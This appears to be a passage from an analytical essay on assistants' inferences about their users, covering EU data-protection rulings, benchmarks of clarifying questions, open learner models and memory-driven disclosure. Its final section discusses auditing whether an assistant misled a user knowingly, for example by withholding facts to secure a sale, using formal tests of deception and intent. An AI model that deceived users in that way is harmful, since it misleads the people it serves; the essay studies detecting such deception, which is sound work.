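The definition also covers conclusions that the user never stated. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his failed exam, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, because the term includes opinions and assessments. By the same reasoning, an assistant's stored assessment of its user should count as personal data too.

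The right of access is strong for written notes, but it is doubtful whether it covers the inferences that no profile page shows. In an earlier judgment, *YS and Others* (2014), the Court decided that the legal analysis in a residence-permit file wasn't itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. A company could try to argue that a model's activations are a similar kind of analysis. It could also point out that it normally discards them once the answer is finished, so there is nothing to copy.

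In *Nowak*, the Court also said that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. A candidate can't use the right to correction to fix his wrong answers, because they are an accurate record of what he knew. Similarly, the novice could have a stored note about her misconception corrected if she never held that belief, but not merely because the belief is false.

Users can also demand an explanation of a decision, but only if it was fully automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. The choice of tone for an answer will rarely qualify. Placing an adult in the restricted version of ChatGPT might, but that isn't settled. In a 2025 case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which arose after a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, the Court ruled that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how.

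The best-known complaints about AI assistants concern what they say about people, not what they assume about their users. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong birth date for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI had replied that it could block the information but not correct it. In March 2025 the group filed another complaint in Norway, after ChatGPT told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a man with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his children.

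In April 2023, the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to let people request the correction of false statements about them, or their erasure if correction was technically impossible. Correction is difficult because such statements come from the model's parameters, which have no separate entry for each person. A profile page does have separate entries, so a company that stores "User likes Nirvana" as text can't plausibly argue that it is unable to change it.

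## When should an assistant ask instead of guessing?

A profile page lets users correct a guess after the assistant has made it. An assistant can sometimes avoid guessing by asking a clarifying question first, but then the user has to wait and do some of the work.

### What a question is worth

An assistant should ask when the expected improvement in its answer outweighs the interruption. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They count three drawbacks to asking: the user has to switch attention, the work stops until the reply arrives, and too many questions make people trust the agent less.

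Suppose someone asks an assistant to recommend a laptop but doesn't mention a budget or what she needs it for. An answer that fits her needs is worth 10 points and a wrong guess is worth 0. Asking a question subtracts 2 points but always leads to a fitting answer, so asking is worth 8. Guessing is worth, on average, 10 times the assistant's confidence in its guess. That is 7 points at 70% confidence, so the assistant should ask, and 9 points at 90%, so it should guess.

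The two options are equal at 80%. More generally, asking is better when

(1 − *p*) × *V* > *c*,

where *p* is the assistant's confidence, *V* is the difference in value between a fitting answer and a wrong one, and *c* is the cost of the question. The rule only works if the confidence is realistic. An assistant that feels 90% sure but is right 60% of the time will guess when it should ask.

Whether to ask depends on the stakes as much as on the assistant's confidence. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). If a wrong guess that does such damage scores −40 points, guessing at 90% confidence is worth only 5 points on average (9 for the likely success minus 4 for the possible damage). The assistant should then ask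 unless it is more than 96% sure.

A third option is to answer and state the assumption: "I'm assuming you want something under $800 for schoolwork." Suppose the user loses half a point by reading this sentence. If the assumption is wrong, she notices, writes back and gets a fitting answer, but she loses 3 points for the time spent on the wrong one.

| Confidence in the guess | Guess silently | Ask first | Answer and state the assumption |
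|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | **8.0** | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.0 | **8.0** | **8.6** |
| 90% | 9.0 | 8.0 | **9.2** |
| 97% | **9.7** | 8.0 | 9.4 |

With these numbers, stating the assumption is best when confidence is between 50% and about 93%, which includes both earlier cases. Below that range the assistant should ask, and above it the extra sentence isn't worth reading.

This result depends heavily on the user noticing the mistake. If she notices half the time, stating the assumption is best only between about 77% and 86%. Stating the assumption also doesn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as permanently deleting files, because the user sees the assumption only after the assistant has acted.

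### How often do assistants ask?

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When the researchers told the models to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

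Most of the models were worse at recognizing clear questions than ambiguous ones. A model that calls nearly every question ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones, so this result may not support the suggestion in the paper's title that the models know a question is ambiguous and don't show it. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones.

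A direct answer to an ambiguous question is sometimes reasonable. If a user asks who played Annie, an assistant can name all three actresses in one sentence, which takes the user less time than answering a clarifying question. Su and Cardie sorted replies into answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so they would presumably count this reply as a direct answer.

Models asked for clarification even less often when they also received Wikipedia passages about the subject. The passages raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% on average, but an encyclopedia can't show which Annie the user has in mind. Su and Cardie think the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable.

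Newer models also rarely ask. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. They then built a test, VagueBench, by removing parts of complete requests, so they knew exactly what was missing.

One complete request was "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications". With the aim removed, it became "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications". With most of the details removed as well, it became "Help me work on this article". The table shows how often five of the seven models asked a question.

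| Model | Aim removed | Aim and details removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |

The other two, both with 8 billion parameters, asked in less than 2% of cases.

The low rates in the first column may be reasonable, because anyone who reads "five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" will guess that the user wants a summary, and will probably be right. The second column is more worrying, because "Help me work on this article" could mean translating it, shortening it or checking its grammar. VagueBench also classifies each first reply as either a question or an answer, so it has no separate category for an answer that states its assumption.

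How often agents ask can vary widely. Pu and colleagues removed information from long tasks and gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 used it in 81% to 97% of its attempts, depending on the set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used it in 79% of attempts at office tasks but only 11% of attempts at repairing code. Gemini 3 Flash never used it when repairing code. The tasks are too different from VagueBench's for a direct comparison, but the results show that models can ask often when they have an explicit way to do so.

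Asking more questions didn't always bring more benefit. In one set of 100 tasks that required other software tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 percentage points more of the tasks when they could ask. But GPT-5.2 asked many more questions, so its gain per question was less than half of Sonnet's.

Models also ask fewer questions when their instructions suggest that questions would burden the user. When the instructions described the user as being in a live session and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they described a busy executive and told the model to make reasonable assumptions about minor details, it asked 124. The questions to the executive were more useful on average, but the agent completed 56% of the intermediate steps, compared with 65% when the user was waiting to help.

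Agents had particular trouble with vague wording. They sometimes noticed when a file name was missing altogether, but when the instructions mentioned "the file", they often confidently picked the wrong one.

### Why training discourages questions

Developers train assistants partly on scores for their replies, and a grader who sees only one reply at a time has little reason to reward a clarifying question. In the laptop example, an assistant with 30% confidence would earn an average of 3 points for guessing. A question might earn 0 because it contains no recommendation, even though the conversation it starts is worth 8. Training on such scores makes the assistant more likely to guess, however unsure it is.

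Su and Cardie favor this explanation, as do Zhang and colleagues. It is plausible, but neither team tested it by training the same model once on single replies and once on whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently better at asking. They also found that with an instruction encouraging questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked about the vaguest requests 47.2% of the time, up from 2.0%. They conclude that training had suppressed an ability the model already had.

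With the same instruction, the model also asked questions on 42.8% of the complete requests, compared with 38.4% of those missing only the aim. The instruction seems to have made the model ask more often but hardly improved its choice of when to ask.

### How to train a model to ask

Zhang and colleagues' training method, DialogGRPO, scores a question by what it leads to later in the conversation. It works as follows:

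1. The researchers start with a vague request whose missing details they know. They describe the state of the conversation by the set of details the assistant has so far.
2. At each state, a strong language model that can see the missing details proposes several questions. A simulated user answers each one. An answer with new details leads to a new state. Questions that reveal nothing new remain in the data as bad examples.
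3. The assistant can learn the budget first and the purpose second, or the other way around. Both routes end with the same details, so the researchers merge such states. This turns a branching tree of conversations into a compact graph.
4. Each question gets a reward with two parts. One grows with the number of details the question reveals at once, up to a limit. The other looks ahead. It averages over several possible continuations of the conversation, scoring how well the details collected by the end cover the user's needs and subtracting a charge for every question on the way.
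5. The method compares each question with the other candidates at the same state. Its advantage is *A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *R* is the question's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' rewards.
6. The assistant learns to write the candidate questions, with a weight of exp(*A* / *β*) for each. The number *β* controls how strongly training favors the best ones.

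Suppose there are three candidate questions for the laptop request. The first is about both budget and purpose, the second is only about budget, and the third is about a favorite color. Their rewards are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which give advantages of about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. With *β* = 1 the weights are 3.4, 1 and 0.3, so the assistant learns about eleven times as much from the best question as from the worst.

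The penalty for each question corresponds to the cost *c* in the decision rule. If a developer raises it, the assistant should ask less often. Zhang and colleagues recommend adjusting how often an assistant asks based on what it is used for.

After this training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a clarifying question on 88.4% of the requests with a missing aim and 91.2% of the vaguest ones. It asked on only 5.2% of complete requests, compared with 1.6% before training. The paper credits this restraint to the comparison among candidate questions. A simpler version that only imitated the best paths through the graph asked on 82.0%, 85.6% and 6.4%, respectively. Most of the change therefore seems to come from the good examples, with the comparison adding a few points.

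The answers improved too, but not always because of the questions. Zhang and colleagues scored each final answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered what the user wanted. When only the aim was missing, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.64. It rose by about as much on complete requests, from 0.58 to 0.74, although the model hardly asked anything. The questions clearly helped on the vaguest requests, where the score rose from 0.38 to 0.67. Some of the questions about a missing aim may therefore have been unnecessary under the decision rule.

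The habit of asking carried over only partly to other kinds of ambiguity. On ambiguous factual questions like those Su and Cardie used, the trained model asked 16.3% of the time, up from 1.1%. A second model, Gemma3-27B, reached 34.4%.

### Counting useless questions

An assistant can reach the right answer and still waste the user's time. RegretBench, a test that Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built from ambiguous questions and product searches, scores the whole conversation:

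score = success − cost − penalties.

Success is 1 if the assistant settles on the meaning the user intended and 0 otherwise. The deduction for length grows with the amount of text the assistant produces. The penalties apply, for example, to questions that can't distinguish between the possible meanings or that come after the meaning is clear.

Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right meaning 84% of the time with an average of 1.4 rounds of questions, and scored 0.66. K2-Think V2 found it 74% of the time, but took 4.1 rounds and scored −4.2. Most of that loss came from the length of its output, so the score partly reflects wordiness rather than bad questions.

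Ta and colleagues also compare each model with the best immediate guess and with a reference strategy that plans its questions from a list of the possible meanings. A *normalized regret* of 0 means that the model did as well as the reference strategy, and 1 means that it did no better than guessing at once. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 0.56, so it achieved a little less than half of the reference strategy's gain over guessing. In product search, the best of the three models tested had 0.99, which means the benefit of its questions barely outweighed the burden of asking them. The other two would have done better to guess.

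The users in all these tests are simulated, usually by another language model. VagueBench's simulated user supplies a missing detail whenever the assistant asks for it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues expect their gains to be an upper limit. Real people may give half an answer, change the subject or not know what they want yet.

In RegretBench, Qwen 3.5 Flash went from 1.1 to 2.0 rounds of questions when the simulated user became vague, and to 2.3 when the user gave contradictory answers. With the contradictory user, its normalized regret rose from 0.75 to 1.00, so asking no longer had any advantage over guessing. Llama 4 Maverick also needed more rounds, but its success rate barely changed.

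The decision rule can account for this. In the laptop example, asking was worth 8 points because the user's reply always resolved the uncertainty. If the reply is useless, the assistant has to guess anyway and has lost 2 points by asking. At 70% confidence, a question is worth asking only if it gets a useful reply more than two-thirds of the time.

### Questions about false premises

Sometimes a request is complete but contains a mistake. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) test how assistants handle both missing information and mistakes, using AskBench, which they built from exam questions in medicine, mathematics and other subjects. In one half of AskBench, they removed facts needed for the answer, such as a patient's age and medical history. In the other, they kept the facts but had the user confidently assert something false, such as a wrong step in a calculation.

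The researchers measured how often the assistant obtained every missing fact or corrected every false claim before answering, and how often it asked a needless question once everything was settled. Only 12% of GPT-4.1's answers came after it had obtained all the missing facts. For false claims, 60% of its answers came after it had corrected them all, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Neither model asked many needless questions.

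Zhao and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on missing facts and one on false claims. The table shows how the copies handled false claims.

| Model | Corrected every false claim | Asked a needless question | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 1% | 44% |
| Trained on missing facts | 64% | 21% | 63% |
| Trained on false claims | 89% | 46% | 55% |

The copy that had practiced on false claims corrected the most of them, but it asked a needless question in nearly half of its conversations and gave fewer correct answers than the other copy. In a stricter test that allowed only one chance to speak before the final answer, it was more accurate than the other copy.

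The reward explains some of the needless questions. During training, the model lost 0.8 points for a question that addressed none of the open points and 2 points for answering before the last turn. The reward therefore favored more questions when the model was unsure. The decision rule would penalize a premature answer only when the benefit of asking a question outweighed its drawbacks.

### What the user wants and what the user knows

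Nearly all this research is about what the user wants. VagueBench hides the user's aims and requirements, RegretBench hides the intended meaning, and Pu and colleagues remove instructions that the agent needs. AskBench comes closer to testing what the user knows, but its users state their false beliefs. The novice in the safety-test example never mentions her false belief, so the assistant would have to infer it or ask.

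*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) starts from a user's mistaken belief about the system. A customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay her rent, expecting it to charge her credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays immediately from her checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. Her request was incomplete because she was wrong about what the chatbot would do.

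The researchers turned such cases into planning puzzles and asked several open models to identify the user's full goals. None asked a question on its own, but the prompt had requested the goals directly. When told to ask questions first, the models did much better on some types of puzzle. Their questions were about the user's goals, and they didn't have to discover the user's mistaken picture of the situation because they were given a description of it.

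Asking users about their knowledge is harder than asking about their preferences. The laptop buyer knows her budget, but the novice doesn't know that she is wrong about the test. If the assistant asks whether she understands how the test works, she may sincerely say yes. "How many unsafe products would you expect to pass?" is a better question, because the reply "maybe one in ten" reveals the misconception without her having to recognize it. Questions like this will make some users feel that they are sitting an exam.

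In her case, giving every user the true pass rate is simpler, and an expert can read it faster than they could answer a question. Asking what the user knows is more useful when the explanation would be long, or when the user could have too many different misconceptions for the assistant to address. None of these benchmarks measures whether assistants choose well between explaining and asking.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

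OpenAI's Model Spec has included both asking and stating assumptions since at least February 2025, when its guidelines included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" (listed by the AI commentator Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Under the October 2025 version, which contains the example of the deleted files, the assistant should consider which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. An August 2026 update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

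The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer.

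Good use of memory should reduce the need for questions. If a saved note gives the laptop buyer's budget, the assistant needn't ask for it. But if the note is two years old and the budget has changed, an assistant that relies on it will skip the question that would have revealed the change. Su and Cardie found that models ask less when given extra context, even when that context doesn't show what the user means, which suggests that this risk is real. In such cases an assistant could mention the note it relied on, which takes the user less effort than answering a question.

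Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Choosing between asking and guessing is often hard, since the options in the laptop example differ by less than a point at 75% or 85% confidence.

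Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and character Anthropic wants Claude to have, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out any rule the company might have written. A fixed confidence threshold for asking would fit poorly with this approach, but OpenAI's "when appropriate" doesn't set one either. On VagueBench's vaguest requests, the two companies' models asked at similar rates, 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 10.8% for GPT-5.4.

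## Do people notice and correct wrong inferences?

Even an assistant that asks often will have to guess about many things, and some of its guesses will be wrong. A user can correct a wrong guess only if she looks at it, recognizes the error and fixes it. If half of users look, half of those recognize the error and half of those fix it, seven out of eight users are left with the error.

### What tutoring software shows its students

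People have been checking machine estimates of themselves longer in education than in any other field. A tutoring program uses a student's answers and other activity to build a learner model, a user model mostly limited to what the student knows and misunderstands. An *open* learner model is one the student can see. *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes* (Bull and Kay, 2013) gives several reasons for opening these models: students can make them more accurate, reflect on their own understanding, and exercise a right to see what a system stores about them.

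Some displays are very simple. SQL-Tutor, which teaches a database language, shows six bars, with green for correct understanding, red for incorrect understanding and white for material the student hasn't reached. OLMlets, which accompanied university courses, also put misconceptions into words, such as "You may believe that denominators are added when adding fractions". The novice in the safety-test example would need a statement like this, but the ChatGPT notes that Dash and colleagues collected seldom contained one.

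In Judy Kay's *scrutable* user models, people can also examine the evidence behind an estimate. Her group's SIV display covered hundreds of concepts from a course on interface design. Some of its evidence came from marks, and some from comparing the time a student spent on each slide of a recorded lecture with the length of the audio. Students disagreed about how much weight each source deserved. That seems reasonable, since a student who left a lecture playing without listening would know to discount the credit she got for it.

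Students do look at these displays. Bull's *Open Learner Models for Language Learning* reports on 245 learner models in OLMlets, from eight courses in 2005–2006. Students answered 35,467 questions and inspected their knowledge levels 33,759 times, nearly once per question. They inspected their misconceptions only 1,872 times. The misconception figure covers five of the courses, and students with no recorded misconceptions had little to inspect, but the gap is still large. Taking a course also gave these students a reason to look, which most users of an assistant don't have.

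### Editing, persuading and negotiating

Tutoring researchers have tried three main ways to let students correct a learner model. With *editing*, the student changes an entry and the system accepts the change. With *persuasion*, the student has to justify the change, usually by answering more questions, and the system decides whether to accept it. With *negotiation*, either side can challenge the other, ask for reasons or suggest a compromise.

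*Did I Say What I Think I Said* (Bull and Pain, 1995) describes an early negotiated model, for a language-learning program called Mr Collins. For example, a student could tell the program that she had forgotten something since the last session, and the program could ask her to take a short test before it changed its estimate of her knowledge. In a preliminary evaluation, students were willing to inspect their models.

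Students may not want the final say over a system's model of them. In *Student Preferences for Editing, Persuading, and Negotiating the Open Learner Model*, Mabbott and Bull let students try all three ways of changing the model. Many were less comfortable editing it directly than proposing changes for the system to decide on. Some students in earlier research considered editing to be cheating because they took the display for an assessment.

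This preference makes more sense for a user's knowledge than for facts such as her home city, which she knows better than any software does. An assistant could therefore take her word for where she lives but ask a question or two before accepting that she understands safety tests.

*Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008) compared negotiating over the model with only viewing it. Twenty-five children aged 10 and 11 spent two hours in total using a system that covered six science topics. They rated their own knowledge, answered multiple-choice questions and saw the system's rating beside their own. One group could also discuss any differences with a chatbot. The children's ratings differed from the system's on an average of 3.88 topics at first and 1.52 by the end. The average fell by 3.15 in the chatbot group and by 1.5 in the other.

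Kerly and Bull interpret this as better self-assessment, but what they measured was agreement with the system. When a child disagreed, the first option the chatbot offered was to change her rating to match the system's. The system's rating could also change quickly. After each answer, it calculated

new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × result,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* sets the weight of the latest answer. Scores below 0.25 counted as "low", and scores from 0.5 to 0.75 as "good". In one exchange, two right answers moved a child from "low" to "good" on evaporation. With *α* = 0.3, for instance, two right answers would take a score of 0.20 to 0.44 and then to 0.61. A child could guess two answers, so moving closer to this estimate doesn't always mean moving closer to the truth.

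### Planted errors

Testing whether people's corrections make a model more accurate requires knowing which entries are wrong, so in *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model*, Britland planted errors. Twenty students who had passed a C programming course answered questions on up to six topics. The system then showed them statements of the form "You believe X", each with a rating they could freely change on a five-point scale from "believe" to "not believe".

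Britland had the system reverse two entries without telling the students. One reversed entry attributed a misconception to students who had answered correctly, and the other credited them with something they had got wrong. Fifteen of the 20 students at least partly corrected the wrongly attributed misconception, eight of them by the full four points. Nobody corrected the false credit. After all their edits, 15 students had made themselves look stronger than they were.

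The obvious explanation is that people object to being underrated but not overrated. Another is that the students couldn't tell when they were overrated, since 11 of them had rated their own programming ability higher than their answers justified. The order of the topics may also have mattered, because students edited the first topic most and the sixth not at all.

A more innocent possibility is that a student who didn't believe X reads "You believe X", where X is true, and accepts it, so the entry is no longer false. Displays like this can also teach people about themselves. Bull and Kay mention parents who discovered their own misconceptions while using a learner model designed to help them teach their children fractions.

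False credit, where an assistant assumes knowledge the user lacks, is the more dangerous error. An assistant that takes the novice for an expert leaves out the explanation of the safety test, and she would find it hard to notice what is missing. If it wrongly assumes that she misunderstands the test, she only has to read an explanation she didn't need. Britland's result suggests that a profile page would mostly fix this less dangerous error. But the study had just 20 students and one planted error of each kind, so it needs repeating with assistants.

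### Accepting a random verdict

The students could at least compare the display with what they knew about C, and TalkTuner's participants could compare its guess about their age with their real age. People have less evidence to check against when a machine judges their mood or personality.

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. A gauge beside the text, presented as a measure of how positive or negative their writing was, moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction. The participants gave its accuracy a median rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate".

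Some participants tested the gauge and still believed in it. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw it rise both times, and concluded that it associated family and trust with good things. Another blamed themselves for its mistakes: "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as if it could detect the real feelings behind their words.

This was a small pilot, and the first four participants helped fix problems with the design. The gauge drifted either up or down, so it would match a generally good or bad mood about half the time by chance, which makes a median of 5 less surprising. The excuses are more worrying than the ratings, because the participants who made them noticed that the gauge didn't fit and then explained the mismatch away.

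Springer and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Warshaw and colleagues of KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts. Participants could correct the paragraph it wrote about them, but they hesitated even when they disagreed with it or found it unflattering. One said, "that's who the system says I am". Britland's students, by contrast, readily removed an unflattering error, perhaps because they could be more certain of a fact about C than anyone can be of how agreeable or conscientious they are.

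Explaining how a system makes inferences about people may not help them judge its accuracy. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested explanations with a working emotion detector. The explanations made some participants think the detector was more accurate and others less.

### Checking an assistant's memory

Public data on how often people open, edit or delete what an assistant has stored about them is hard to find, though the companies could presumably count this from their own logs. Researchers have measured how the information comes to be stored. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, close to the 4% that Dash and colleagues found in a smaller collection.

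*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* contrasts this result with OpenAI's assurance that users are "in control of what ChatGPT remembers". A note that ChatGPT saves automatically isn't necessarily unwanted, and the user can still delete it. But a user who never asked for a note may not know it exists, and so has little reason to check it for mistakes. She is probably more likely to come across a wrong inference when it appears in an answer.

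### Correcting an error gives something away

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated 80 conversations between an assistant and each of 300 users. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, each with 24 attributes of a real respondent to a US Census Bureau survey, such as age, income and health insurance. Four other models took turns as the assistant, which wrote a summary after every conversation. In one of the two conditions, the assistant could consult its earlier summaries while answering.

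By the end, the models could correctly infer 59.3% of the attributes from the summaries if the assistant had consulted its memory, and 53.3% if it hadn't. (These averages give less weight to attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.)

Users revealed more to the assistant with memory because its replies drew on what they had already told it, which led them to add details that it also recorded. In one example, a user mentioned changing shifts at work, and the assistant recorded this. In a later conversation, its answer assumed the user did shift work, the user agreed and added a new detail, and the assistant recorded that too. Users' opening messages revealed about as much in both conditions. In later messages, after the assistant had replied, users revealed an attribute 18.5% of the time when it had memory and 12.1% when it didn't.

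The loop also reinforces itself. In ten further conversations, the researchers had another model remove every mention of certain attributes from the assistant's answers. This prevented 21 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes, compared with the roughly 9 expected if a mention affected only the user's next message.

About 3% of the assistant's answers repeated something false about the user from an earlier conversation. The table shows what happened next, both for users who spoke freely and for reticent ones, whom the researchers had told not to state any of their attributes. (A filter also blocked messages in which reticent users did so anyway.)

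| Response to a false value | Users who spoke freely | Reticent users |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected it | 31% | 3% |
| Declined to discuss it | 1% | 9% |
| Let it pass | 68% | 88% |
| Model inferred the same false value at the next check | 33% | 52% |

Users who want to keep personal information private can't correct a wrong inference without disclosing some of it. If the assistant assumes that a divorced woman is married, she can't correct the mistake without revealing something about her marital status.

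Refusing to discuss a subject can also reveal information about the user. When health insurance came up, reticent users who were uninsured declined to discuss it 21% of the time, compared with 7% for those who were insured. After a refusal, the model's next guess was right more often for uninsured users (41%, against 27% without a refusal) and less often for insured users (71%, against 90%). Claude decided when these users refused, so the pattern reflects what Claude treats as sensitive, and real people may behave differently.

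Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, who each had 30 conversations about matters in their own lives. The researchers asked them not to state any of eight attributes. When the assistant had memory and mentioned one of these attributes, participants corrected it 5% of the time and let it pass 80% of the time. Many of the mentions may have been right, and the researchers didn't record the true values, so the 80% doesn't show how often participants let errors pass. After the last conversation, the model correctly guessed three to six of the eight attributes. For seven of the participants, these included at least one attribute they couldn't recall stating.

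Kaneko and colleagues use "leakage" for the share of attributes that a model can infer correctly. Tutoring researchers would call much the same quantity the accuracy of the user model, and they want to increase it. Whether a correction is worth making therefore depends on what it reveals and what the user gains from it. The novice gains a lot if her assistant knows what she thinks a passed test shows, but also knowing her citizenship would do little to improve most of its answers.

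The study may overstate how trapped users are, since the simulated users could correct the assistant only by talking to it. On a profile page, the divorced woman could delete "married" without replacing it. That would reveal less, although a deletion can be informative too, as when Gemini kept a trace of the cats Ellis had deleted from its memory.

The most successful remedy was instructing the assistant not to state, presuppose or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. With the two models tested, leakage fell from 58% to 53%, the same rate as without memory. Helpfulness hardly changed (4.3 out of 5, up from 4.2), and coherence with earlier conversations fell only from 4.5 to 4.2. Rewriting the users' messages to remove personal clues reduced leakage further, to 49%, but coherence dropped to 3.3, almost as low as without memory.

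The drawback of the instruction is that users can't notice a wrong assumption that the answer never mentions. But the instruction covers attributes such as income and education, and the assistant may still use what people have asked for, tried or preferred. An assistant could follow the instruction and still tell the novice what it assumes she knows about the safety test.

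## Does a visible user model make honesty toward that user checkable?

An auditor can't tell from the transcript of the bare safety-test answer whether the assistant misled the novice by mistake or on purpose. A record of the assistant's user model at that moment would let the auditor find out with two checks. In the *listener check*, the auditor establishes whether the model was accurate, often by asking the user. In the *answer check*, the auditor assumes the user was as the model described and works out whether the answer would move such a person toward the truth.

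### Auditing the safety-test answer

Suppose the product is unsafe and the assistant knows that nine in ten unsafe products pass the test. The assistant tells the novice that the product passed, while its display reads "expert, 90%". She later tells the auditor that she knew nothing about the test, so the assistant fails the listener check.

For the answer check, the auditor needs the results of the earlier example, in which the bare sentence took an expert from 50% to 51.4% and a novice from 50% to 90.5%. An assistant that is 90% sure it is talking to an expert should expect its listener to end, on average, at

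0.9 × 51.4% + 0.1 × 90.5% ≈ 55%.

The assistant expected to mislead her by about 5 points but misled her by 40. Nearly all of the difference comes from its wrong model of her, which makes this an honest mistake. If the display had read "novice, 90%", the assistant would have expected her belief to be 87%, and it could not have claimed that it misled her unknowingly.

| Listener | Display | Expected belief | Actual belief | Finding |
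|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Expert, 90% | 55% | 90% | Honest mistake |
| Novice | Novice, 90% | 87% | 90% | Misled her knowingly |
| Expert | Expert, 90% | 55% | 51% | Hardly misled |
| Expert | Novice, 90% | 87% | 51% | Would have misled a novice |

The last row is a case that nobody would find by looking for harm, because the expert came away with an almost unchanged belief.

The auditor also has to decide how unsure the assistant can be for its mistake to still count as honest. With a display of "expert, 60%", the expected belief is 67%, and an assistant that unsure has little excuse for leaving out a short qualification. Arguably, it should have added the qualification even at 90%.

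### Mistake, neglect or intent

A speaker can know that an answer will mislead someone without wanting it to. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition of deception that Ward had developed with other colleagues. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the claim, and the speaker doesn't believe it. This definition bases belief on behavior, so someone believes a claim if they act as though they had observed it to be true and would have acted differently had they observed it to be false.

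Their example is a war game. A defender, who is strong 90% of the time, either defends or retreats. The attacker sees only this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak defender that retreats is attacked and gets 1 point, while one that bluffs by defending avoids the attack and gets 2. If the attacker were certain to stay away, a weak defender would retreat and get 3, so it bluffs in order to prevent the attack.

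*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this reasoning into a general test of intent, based on whether an agent would change its behavior if the outcome were guaranteed. The test separates aims from side effects. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance money intends to get the payment. He doesn't intend to destroy the neighbor's car, even if he knows it will burn, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

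An auditor could rerun the novice's conversation with one change, so that the assistant thinks she has already bought the product. If it now mentions that most unsafe products pass, it probably left this out the first time to get the sale. If it still leaves this out, it may just tend to give short answers.

Ward and colleagues got mixed results when they tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 urged them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get the user help. But GPT-4 also translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew its attention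 to the danger.

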